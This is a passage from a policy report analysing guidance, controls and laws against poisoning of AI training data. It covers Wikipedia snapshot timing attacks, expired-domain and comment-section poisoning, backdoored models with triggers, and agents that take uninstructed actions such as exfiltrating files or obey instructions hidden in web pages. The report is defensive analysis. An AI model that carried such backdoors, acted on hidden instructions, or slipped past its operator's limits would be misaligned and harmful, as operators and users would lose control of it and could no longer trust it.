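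An article that came up ten hours into the last snapshot will therefore come up about ten hours into the next. Most predictions fell within roughly 30 minutes of the time the team later reconstructed. To allow for uncertainty in the reconstruction as well, the researchers assumed that an attacker could edit a page within about an hour of its snapshot. They found that about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour.

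They then estimated how much of English Wikipedia an attacker could poison. For each article, they calculated the probability that nobody would revert a malicious edit before the snapshot, counting it as zero if the edit might have come too late to be included. With the best timing, the average across all articles was 6.5%. Out of concern for Wikipedia's volunteers, they made no edits and used only the public edit history.

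The agencies report that malicious actors "would be able to" poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, which is a firmer claim than the research supports. Carlini and colleagues chose the best timing with hindsight, and they expected limits on editing speed and blocks on accounts to keep a real attacker well below that share. But they also allowed only one attempt per article. The attack is worrying even if the true share is much smaller, since a few hundred articles would be a tiny fraction of that 6.5%. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

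Hashes don't help here, since the snapshot already contains the edit when anyone first hashes it. The agencies instead advise collectors such as Wikipedia to process articles in random order, or to freeze the content long enough for reviewers to catch bad edits before release. The research suggests that if Wikipedia spread a random order evenly over 24 hours, a malicious edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot about 89.5% of the time, because volunteers catch vandalism in 2.5 hours on average, about a tenth of that window. Holding the snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections from that period would remove 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Both figures fall if attackers use many accounts to restore their edits or pick pages that few people watch. The agencies concede that neither measure catches subtle edits that look valid to a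 human reader.

All of this advice is for Wikipedia's operator. The utility from the earlier example can follow only the advice for users, which is to use snapshots that a trusted party has verified. The agencies do not name such a party or describe what it would check.

### Crawled pages

The agencies treat general web crawls as the riskiest category because a crawl has no curator to catch malicious edits and no clean earlier copy to hash. Their main suggestion is a consensus approach, in which a developer trusts an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites.

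The consensus approach also comes from Carlini and colleagues, who wrote that users "could" adopt it and left the details to future work. The agencies changed this to "should" in their sheet. The approach may work for captioned images, because popular pictures appear on many sites. But most text appears only once, so a developer who kept only repeated passages would lose most of the corpus. The approach also depends on attackers struggling to reach many sites. The comment-section attack that Graf and colleagues studied relies on automated posting, so a poisoned comment could easily appear more widely than a legitimate paragraph. Consensus also conflicts with the agencies' recommendation to remove duplicates, unless the developer counts the copies first.

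The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for due diligence not to use web-crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists. This is clear and probably good advice for a hospital or defence contractor that wants to train its own model. Following it would have prevented the comment attack by excluding the source. It does not cover the more common case, in which an organisation uses a model that a frontier developer has already trained on crawled text. The agencies warn that a poisoned model passes the problem on to whatever others build from it, and they rely on the model's supplier for assurance.

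### Screening for poisoned records

The sheet comes closest to a method for catching report 7,350 in its section on maliciously modified data. The agencies recommend using algorithms to find statistical outliers, filtering data before every round of training or fine-tuning, protecting training pipelines, and having groups of models vote on an answer. They also ask for complete and accurate metadata, since a missing collection date or an altered description can mislead the people who screen the data.

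Most of these techniques overlap with the defences in the NIST taxonomy and share their weaknesses, notably against poison that reads like ordinary text. The sheet includes few of NIST's warnings about these limits, so a reader could conclude that a standard anomaly detector reliably removes poison.

To counter deliberately inaccurate information, the agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned examples are few. This recommendation has aged badly. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and in *Homeopathic Learning* suggest that the condition matters more than the advice, and an organisation cannot know whether it meets the condition without knowing how much poison its data contains. One way the agencies suggest to get more data is to make slightly varied copies of existing examples, but this also copies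 any poison among them.

The last of the sheet's three main topics is data drift, in which the inputs to a working system gradually come to differ from its training data. Drift isn't an attack, and the remedies are monitoring, cleaning the data, and retraining. The agencies say that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests poisoning by an attacker. This rule has exceptions in both directions. The agencies' own first example of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which changes every value at once. A backdoor is an attack, but it doesn't change performance at all until someone uses the trigger. A sudden fall in accuracy might be a reason to investigate, but steady accuracy is no evidence that the training data was clean.

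### What a supplier could certify

Few organisations can inspect a supplier's training data, so the agencies say that data users "should strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to certify formally that their systems are free of "known compromised data". Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, should certify the same about their training data and give assurances about its sources. Curators should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

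The word "known" limits the first two certificates. The agencies don't require suppliers to search their data, and they point to no list of compromised data to check it against. This favours suppliers that search least, because a company that has never examined its data can truthfully sign, while one that searches carefully and finds 50 suspicious documents must remove or explain them first.

A certificate that a dataset's maintainers know of no compromised data can be true and still offer little protection. When Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for signs of tampering in 2022, they found none, so its maintainers could have honestly issued such a certificate and cited the search as evidence. But at the time, $1,000 would have bought control of about 200,000 of the dataset's images, and the certificate would not have protected anyone who downloaded it after such a purchase.

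A supplier could make narrower statements that carry more information. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Statement | What the supplier must have done | Poison it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "We know of no compromised data." | Nothing | Any that nobody has reported |
| "Every file matches the hash we recorded on 1 March." | Hashed the files and checked them again | Any that arrived before 1 March |
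| "We took the data from these sources on these dates." | Kept a log | Any in the listed sources |
| "Our filters caught 92 of 100 poisoned documents that we planted." | Tested its filters | Any unlike the planted documents |
| "The data contains no malicious material." | More than anyone can do at web scale | None, if it were true |

The fourth statement resembles a suggestion elsewhere in the sheet. The agencies write that, ideally, curators and model providers would attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. This is a better request than a certificate about known data, because a supplier that never checked its data would have no evidence to supply. Buyers could also use the evidence to compare suppliers. But filters that catch crude planted gibberish may miss natural-sounding text, so a buyer would need to know what text the supplier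 planted in its tests as well as the score.

The sheet doesn't specify who should sign a certificate, whether a supplier must update the certificate after learning of a problem, or what a buyer can do if the certificate proves false. Buyers who want rules on any of these points have to write them into a contract.

The agencies hedge most where the problem is hardest. Users should screen incoming data "as much as possible" and remove inaccurate information "to the extent feasible", while the instructions to hash, sign and abort a run with a failed certificate have few such qualifications. Some of the hedging reflects real uncertainty, as the agencies write that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods at web scale and call the task a best-effort endeavour. But an organisation that screened only 1% of its data could claim to have followed the advice, and no one could show otherwise.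 The passages on hashing, signing and storage are specific enough for an organisation that controls its own data to copy into an internal procedure. They are not enforceable, because the agencies attach no inspections or penalties.

### Guidance since the data sheet

Later guidance has moved from data towards the systems built on it. Australia's cyber agency has led related work on securing AI supply chains, which include the training data, models and software that an organisation receives from outside. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Agencies from the same four countries wrote it with Canada's cyber security centre, and CISA's list does not include the FBI.

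The guidance recommends more than 100 practices, according to a summary in the National Law Review, for risks such as an agent that gains excessive privileges or impersonates another. Its advice on training, under the heading of developing agents securely, is to go beyond standard methods and use tailored ones. The guidance's main value against poisoning is probably indirect, because an organisation that limits what an agent may do also limits what a backdoored agent can do, whether or not anyone finds the backdoor. Such limits protect against the commands that Hu and colleagues planted better than any check on the data would.

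On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and NIST) issued a document with ten voluntary recommendations, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break through the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

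This definition excludes poisoning. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, explain that the agencies treat the acts of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so they do not consider those acts the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga reads the definition the same way and counts the exclusion among the document's blind spots.

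The exclusion makes some sense, because the document is about agents that depart from their instructions without an outside attacker, and a developer needs to fix a different problem when somebody planted the behaviour. But responders can't tell the two apart at the start. If an agent in a test suddenly copies files to an unknown server, its logs may look much the same whether it found this route by itself or a poisoned document taught it to respond to a trigger. A company that sorts its incidents by this definition has to establish the cause first, and a backdoor that went undetected in every earlier test may be the last cause it considers. Ordinary rules on reporting cyberattacks may still apply to a backdoored model, since it has been the target of an attack. But the agencies ask companies to send details of control incidents to specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA, and a backdoor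 could be left out of those reports.

The practices would be of some use after a poisoning. National Law Review lists the evidence that companies should preserve, including the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), and logs of what the agent did. Checkpoints could help to show when a backdoor appeared. The list omits the training data, which investigators would need to trace the backdoor to particular documents. The advice on recovery fits poisoning less well. The advice is to rebuild from verified baselines, which include the model's weights. If the backdoor came from the pretraining data, the verified weights contain it and will still match their hash.

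NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving training and testing data and the AI supply chain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is also considering splitting its general incident guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and another on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. A responder might well file a backdoored agent under the second part because of what it did, although it would belong in the first because of how it was made.

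## Security controls an auditor can check

The allied agencies advise organisations to log the origin of their data, but an organisation could do this in many ways, and an auditor would have no agreed test for whether it had done enough. Control catalogues supply such tests. The main American catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, lists more than 1,000 safeguards in 20 families, including access control, configuration management and supply chain risk management. Federal agencies must apply it to their own systems, but for most other organisations it is optional unless a contract requires it.

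### How one control works

The control closest to the agencies' advice is SR-04, "Provenance". An organisation that adopts it must "document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" for certain systems, system components and associated data. The catalogue leaves a blank for the organisation to list these items, and NIST calls such a blank an organisation-defined parameter. A discussion after each control explains it without adding requirements. Some controls also have optional enhancements, identified by a number in brackets, such as SI-07(05).

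A companion volume, SP 800-53A, tells assessors how to test each control. For SR-04, it breaks the sentence into four statements, and the assessor marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied":

- The organisation has defined which systems, components and data need provenance.
- It documents their provenance.
- It monitors that provenance.
- It maintains that provenance.

The assessor can examine plans and records, interview staff, and test the process. For example, the water utility that bought 10,000 maintenance reports to fine-tune a model might write "all data used to fine-tune models" in the blank. An assessor could then read its supply chain plan, ask the engineer how she logs a new file, and trace 40 of the reports to a supplier, a date and any signed revisions. If two of the 40 had no entry, the assessor would mark the second statement "other than satisfied", and the utility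 would have to close the gap or explain why it accepted the risk.

The blank also weakens the control, because a utility that filled it in with "servers and network equipment" could satisfy all four statements without logging the origin of any training records.

SI-07, which covers the integrity of software, firmware and information, leaves the organisation to specify what it will check for unauthorised changes and what it will do when it finds one. Enhancement SI-07(05) requires an automatic response, such as shutting the system down. If the organisation specifies these suitably, an auditor could use the controls to test whether it follows the agencies' instruction to abort a training run after a failed check.

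Neither SR-04 nor SI-07 stops poison that was in the data from the start. Enhancement SI-10(05) could, because it restricts a system's inputs to sources or formats that the organisation has approved. But a developer would have to decide whether to trust a web crawl. Accepting the crawl would let in the poisoned newspaper comment, while rejecting it would remove most of the developer's pretraining text.

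NIST also publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. SI-07 is in the moderate baseline. SR-04 is in none of them, so an agency adopts it only by choice or because another document requires it.

### What an AI overlay could add

An overlay could be that other document. According to NIST, an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance and fill in the blanks. An AI overlay could therefore fill in the blank in SR-04 with "all training and fine-tuning data", and the organisation would no longer choose what to enter.

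NIST proposed a series of such overlays in a concept paper of 14 August 2025, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026, it changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the name, which became COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project's home page, lists five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using a generative assistant
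- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The overlays will be voluntary. NIST tells organisations that they can borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

### The January 2026 outline

NIST (2026) wrote the most detailed published text, an annotated outline of the predictive-AI overlay, for a workshop on 14 January. It covers two workflows. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, and the organisation updates the model based on the maintenance that turned out to be necessary. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, and the organisation updates it after interviews and hires.

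To select controls, NIST maps the attack classes in its taxonomy to the catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the use case. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a private company might have to put a couple of hundred controls in place first. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and plans to revisit it.

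NIST drafted example text for 11 controls and named another 48 that it might include. Seven of the 11 have wording that applies to training data or data entering the model.

| Control | What the draft text adds | Attack identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Consider giving training pipelines their own identities and limiting service accounts to specific datasets | .011, .013 |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Treat data and pipeline configurations as part of the approved set-up | .024, .026 |
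| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Analyse how changes to the data pipeline affect the model's behaviour | .022 |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | Track vulnerabilities in datasets as well as in models and tools | .013, .022, .05, .051 |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | Set acceptable levels of trust and reliability for training data | .022 |
| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring | Protect against incoming data that could corrupt the model's data | .031 |
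| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Track interactions with all datasets and detect attempts at poisoning | .031 |

SA-15(01) comes closest to testing the data itself. NIST writes that models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet the organisation's quality metrics, which can include the trustworthiness of the training data. But NIST suggests no metric or threshold. A company could decide that data from any supplier with a signed contract is trustworthy enough, and an assessor could then check only for the contract.

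All the wording in the table comes from the controls' discussion sections. NIST did not change the requirement in any of the 11 controls, and it filled in a blank in only one, RA-05, which covers vulnerability scanning. There it proposes that organisations scan when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals they set themselves. If later drafts keep this pattern, the overlays will give assessors more to ask about but few new grounds for failing an organisation.

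The attack identifiers also need work. NIST's taxonomy uses .022 for evasion, where an attacker manipulates the inputs to a finished model, but it is the only identifier beside the metrics for training data. SI-04(02) mentions poisoning by name, but the identifier beside it is for model extraction, a way of copying a model by querying it. Neither backdoor class (.021 and .023) appears beside any of the 11 controls. NIST calls the list of controls incomplete, so later drafts may fill these gaps. They may also have to match new identifiers, because NIST (2026) issued a draft of the next taxonomy on 9 November. That draft has a second index for attacks on agents, and its comment period ends on 18 December.

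The controls that matter most for the origin and integrity of data are SR-04, SI-07, SI-07(05), SI-10(05) and SR-11, which covers whether components are authentic. All five are among the 48 controls that NIST only named, and NIST has yet to show how it would fill in their blanks.

The choice of workflows also limits how far the outline can address the attacks researchers have demonstrated. An outsider trying to poison the CV-screening model would have to go through interviews, because the company updates the model only on candidates it has interviewed. Poisoning the maintenance model would require access to the sensors or the repair records. Both models learn from data the organisation collects itself, which access controls and logs protect fairly well. Text from the open web matters far more for generative models and the companies that train them.

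### The missing overlay for developers

NIST plans to publish the overlay for AI developers as Internal Report 8605C, after an introductory volume and the overlays for predictive and generative AI. The developer overlay did not exist in early December 2026. The project's home page still listed it as a proposed use case and offered only the concept paper and the January outline, with no public draft of any overlay.

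The schedule has slipped repeatedly. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Its January outline moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the predictive-AI draft that summer and the one for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). Slides by NIST (2026) from the same month gave a wider window of 2026 to early 2027.

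NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. That date looks optimistic for 8605C, the developers' volume, because it comes late in the planned order and the first volume is already more than a year behind its original date.

### Secure development practices for model producers

Until then, NIST's most direct instructions to developers are in SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues. It adapts NIST's general framework for writing secure software to organisations that produce AI models, build systems on them or buy those systems. Its PW.3 tasks concern the integrity of pretraining, fine-tuning and testing data before use.

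The first task is to analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and to address any problems found. The second is to track the data's provenance where the producer knows it and to document which data has no known provenance. The third is to include adversarial examples in training and testing so that the model learns to resist attacks. A separate task is for producers to protect all this data from unauthorised access and changes.

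A developer that doesn't know where 30% of its corpus came from can still follow the advice in the second task if it keeps a list of those documents, and an auditor can ask to see that list. The auditor could also take a random sample of the remaining 70% and check the claimed sources.

The first task is harder to audit. Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and human review, but they set no minimum for how much data a producer should analyse or what share of planted poison its methods should catch. The document was also published without assessment procedures like those in SP 800-53A, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same producer.

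NIST published the final version of SP 800-218A in July 2024, under an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST still lists the document among the publications the overlays will draw on.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and a profile sets priorities among them for one field. In December 2025, NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE issued a preliminary draft profile for AI, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). For each outcome, the draft sets a priority from 1 to 3 in each of three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

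Megas and colleagues give data inventories (ID.AM-07) top priority for securing AI systems. They advise organizations to "maintain provenance of AI datasets" because modified data could be a sign of poisoning. They also want records of data changes made only in memory during training, such as cropping or rewording examples. This is sensible because a poisoned transformation script would leave every stored file and its hash unchanged.

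Several other rows concern training data. Organisations should use version control to record any change to the data (ID.RA-07), and should track network traffic around their dataset sources to spot supply-chain attacks (ID.AM-03). An incident response plan could include going back to an earlier version of a dataset (ID.IM-04). On incident response, the draft profile is a better guide than the US incident practices of October 2026, which leave out training data.

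For securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues give the lowest priority to assessing critical suppliers before a purchase (ID.RA-10), and write that standard practices apply. This ranking is hard to justify, because a company that buys a dataset has few other chances to ask how the supplier screened it.

The profile is also poorly linked to the SP 800-53 control catalogue. Each row lists related controls, but the row on data inventories and provenance omits SR-04, the control titled "Provenance". It lists only CM-12, CM-13 and SI-12, which concern where information is located, how a system processes personal data, and how long to keep information.

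Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned to issue a fuller public draft during the year, and in May Pillitteri expected it that summer. In mid-November, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered no newer draft. The themes in the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) include the need for consistent AI terms and worries about whether the profile would stay stable over time.

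### The British code and the ETSI standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It has 13 principles, and most of their provisions assign duties to developers, the operators of AI systems, or the people who control the data. Principle 8 covers documentation and directly addresses the poisoning of public data.

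The department reasons that publicly sourced data may be poisoned and that a developer will probably discover this only after training, if at all. Developers shall therefore document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. A sub-provision adds that they should record at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. The stated purpose is to let a developer check whether its datasets contain data from a reported poisoning attack.

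In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A developer could therefore meet the requirement with a general account of its web crawls, without recording the address and time of each page, even though it would need those details to check a particular report.

The Code is voluntary, so even its "shall" provisions bind only those who choose to follow it, and the department appointed no inspector and set no penalty. But a developer must meet those provisions to claim compliance truthfully. One that advertises compliance but keeps no record of its public sources is making a false statement, and a customer who relied on it may have a complaint under a contract or under ordinary law on misleading claims.

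The British government meant the Code to become an international standard from the start. In April 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry-led body with members from well beyond Europe, published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the Code. ETSI later published a full European Standard, EN 304 223. It kept the 13 principles and the duty to document public training data.

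The change of publisher makes the text easier to use in procurement, because a buyer can cite a numbered standard in a tender and ask for evidence that a supplier meets each provision. The change does not by itself give the text legal force in the EU, where a standard helps a company show compliance with the AI Act only after a separate harmonisation process.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, so a buyer can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. An AI bill of materials would also list models and datasets. If a collection of web text turned out to contain poisoned data, every company that held such lists could search them for the collection's name.

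In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the best-known official minimum contents for a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a piece of software. The document was written for ordinary software and sets out seven fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, its relationship to other components, the author of the list, and a timestamp. Megas and colleagues' profile cites the document in its rows on keeping inventories of software and services.

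These fields could describe a dataset as a component, but they would give little information about its contents. The supplier of a crawl is the organisation that ran it, not the millions of sites it visited. The timestamp records when the author assembled the list, which may be months after the data was collected. SPDX, an open format for such lists, has had dataset fields since version 3.0 in 2024, including one for how the data was collected, but a buyer would still have to demand that the supplier fill it in.

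Even a good list would identify only whole datasets. A bank could see from it that its chatbot's model was trained on a particular crawl, but would need the developer's own records to learn whether one poisoned page in that crawl got through the filters.

### Recording where a scraped page came from

Most of these documents call, in some form, for a record of where data came from. Their wording differs enough that an auditor's findings for a single scraped page would depend on which document the auditor applied.

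| Document | What it asks for | Details it fixes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, SR-04 | Document, monitor and maintain provenance of the data the organisation names | None | Applies where an organisation selects it or someone requires it |
| SP 800-218A | Track provenance when known, and document the data that has none | None | Recommendation |
| Cyber AI Profile | Maintain provenance of AI datasets | None | Preliminary draft of voluntary guidance |
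| Allied agencies' sheet | Log the data's path in a signed, append-only ledger | The form of the ledger | Advice |
| UK Code | Document how the developer obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Page address, date and time | "Shall" for the record, "should" for the details, in a voluntary code |
| Software bill of materials | List each component | Supplier, name and version, but no collection date | Applies where a buyer requires it |

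The British wording is the most specific of the six and the only one that would reliably help with the expired-domain attack. Suppose an attacker bought a domain on 1 June and a developer had downloaded images from it in both May and July. If the log recorded only addresses, the developer would have to treat all of those images as suspect. If it also recorded the date and time of each download, the developer could keep the May images and discard the July ones.

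The comment attack is harder to deal with. If a website reports that someone posted poisoned comments between 3 and 9 March, the developer can use its record to find the pages it collected from that site since 3 March. A page saved on 20 March may still contain a poisoned comment unless the site had removed it by then, so the developer has to read the saved copy. The record narrows the search from billions of pages to perhaps a few hundred, but only if someone notices the attack and reports it.

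To check a reported edit against a Wikipedia snapshot, a developer needs to know when the snapshot process copied the edited article, not when the developer downloaded the snapshot. None of the six documents requires or recommends recording the copy time.

The developer also has to keep the record intact through the processing that follows collection. If the page address is lost at any step, the developer can tell that it downloaded the poisoned page but not whether the model trained on it. Common Crawl stores an address and capture time with every page it saves, so anyone who uses its archive starts with this information. Keeping it attached to each document through to the final training files is harder, and only the British requirement to document how the model uses the data comes close to requiring this.

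## How voluntary US guidance becomes binding

A private American company does not break the law merely by ignoring advice on training data from NIST and the allied agencies. The advice becomes binding when Congress, the President or a contracting officer requires someone to follow it. It can also matter in court if a company claimed to follow it but did not.

### Federal agencies

The oldest route is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. A related statute lets the Secretary of Commerce make NIST's standards compulsory for federal systems. The Secretary did so in 2006 with FIPS 200, which requires agencies to choose safeguards from the SP 800-53 catalogue, starting from the baseline for the system's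 impact level.

Only some of the controls relevant to training data become binding. Suppose the Department of Labor fine-tunes a model on its own injury reports and rates the system as moderate impact. It must then adopt SI-07, the control on unauthorised changes, but it need not adopt SR-04, the control on provenance, unless the official who authorises the system adds it. NIST's planned AI overlays will not change this by themselves, since they are voluntary too.

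FISMA defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" and includes authenticity. The poisoned newspaper comment meets both parts of this definition, because the crawler's copy is accurate and came from the newspaper's page.

The act is also limited to systems that an agency uses or that someone runs for it. It does not cover a developer that pretrains a commercial model on its own servers, even if the government later becomes a customer. This is a large gap because agencies often buy models rather than train them. For instance, the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov.

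An inspector general or outside auditor evaluates each agency's security programme every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending for the President, reviews the results. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, can order civilian agencies to act against a particular threat. In 2017 it ordered them to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and it could presumably order them to remove a backdoored model too. But FISMA sets no fines and gives the public no right to sue. No publicly known finding or order under the act has concerned poisoned training data.

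### Defence contracts

Congress enacted the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The definition of covered technology includes "data used in the development of such system", so the framework can cover pretraining and fine-tuning data as well as the finished model.

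The framework will not bind contractors until the Secretary amends the department's procurement rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS) or takes "other similar action". Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department would then have to follow the framework's practices. The law journal Lawfare expects the standards to become requirements in all relevant contracts. A contracting officer could then refuse to pay for work that did not meet them.

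But Congress left the Secretary broad discretion. He must weigh the benefits of security against the cost of slowing AI development, and tailor the requirements narrowly to what each contractor does. He must also draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible, which would allow him to adopt the provenance tasks in SP 800-218A. However, a framework that addressed data poisoning only in a paragraph on staff training would arguably also satisfy the statute.

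Section 1512, which concerns the department's own security, gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The threats listed in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) include model tampering, jailbreaks and "supply chain attacks", but not data poisoning by name. The policy must also set testing and auditing standards that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", a phrase broad enough to cover their training data. A report to Congress on gaps in the department's defences was due on 31 August.

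*AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that the two sections could help the department prepare for outsiders and insiders who poison training data so that a model misbehaves when triggered. The text seems to permit that, but the outcome depends on what the department writes. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, and Congress asked only for a progress report by 16 June 2026. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points to a discouraging precedent. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for checking contractors' security, began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise.

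As of late November 2026, the department does not appear to have published the framework, the DFARS change or the section 1512 policy. Its other decisions suggest that it has put speed first. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department promised new contract language permitting "any lawful use" of AI systems. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) treats the strategy as a sign of how the department may carry out section 1513.

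In July the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have brought in widespread certification by outside assessors. That phase was due to start on 10 November, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Under a memo by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, buyers may now ask for self-assessments instead. Contractors must still comply with SP 800-171, NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information on company systems. Congress wanted the AI framework to extend CMMC where feasible, so the suspension weakens the scheme the department was supposed to build on.

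The nearest thing to a binding data record comes from an instruction by the department's chief information officer that took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software teams using AI must record the models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record goes into the software's evidence package, much like a bill of materials. If a coding model turned out to have a backdoor, the department could search these records for every program written with that model. The wording is less clear on whether teams must also list the model's training data, which few teams could identify for a commercial model.

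Congress could add to these duties in the defence act for fiscal 2027. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports would be compulsory, but the security practices in the guidance would be optional. Defence policy bills often pass as part of the annual act, though this one may not.

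### Contract terms already in use

The government has bound AI suppliers much faster on political neutrality and truthfulness than on training-data integrity. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to require both qualities in the language models they buy. Agencies should treat these terms as material to payment and be able to terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October 2026. They give a contractor 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, and officials may ask how the developer trained the model, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*.

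These terms could incidentally give the government a remedy for some poisoning. If a vendor's model favoured one company over a rival, as the models that Graf and colleagues trained did, an agency could complain that its answers were untruthful without knowing why. But someone would have to notice the slanted answers first, and a backdoor produces no such answers until it is triggered.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has written a contract clause closer to cybersecurity. From 19 October 2026, it applies to new GSA solicitations for systems in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists duties to notify the government of incidents and changes to the model, and to pass certain requirements on to subcontractors.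 Contractors remain responsible even when another company controls the model.

A duty to report model changes would help an agency that suspected that a new version contained a backdoor. But the duties Legal 500 lists protect the government's data and do not include screening the model's pre-sale training data. GSA also narrowed the clause after industry objected to earlier drafts, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

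### National security systems

FISMA leaves the most sensitive federal systems, called national security systems, to separate rules set by the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition as including systems for intelligence, codebreaking, military command and weapons.

In June 2026, President Trump rewrote the policy for these systems with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). Agencies must comply with the committee's directives. Unless the committee decides otherwise, "all relevant standards issued by NIST" are the minimum for these systems.

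On its face, this immediately makes much of NIST's work mandatory. But the memorandum does not define "standards", and NIST distinguishes its compulsory standards, such as FIPS 200, from its guidelines. SP 800-218A, which recommends that developers analyse training data for poisoning, is a guideline. An agency's lawyers could therefore argue that SP 800-218A remains optional under the memorandum, and the committee would have to issue its own directive to settle the point.

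The director of the NSA can also issue an emergency directive to any agency that owns or operates a national security system, if there is a known or reasonably suspected threat. The agency must then take whatever lawful action the director orders, even if a contractor runs the system. This power is useful against backdoors because it requires only reasonable suspicion, and investigators may never prove that a backdoor exists.

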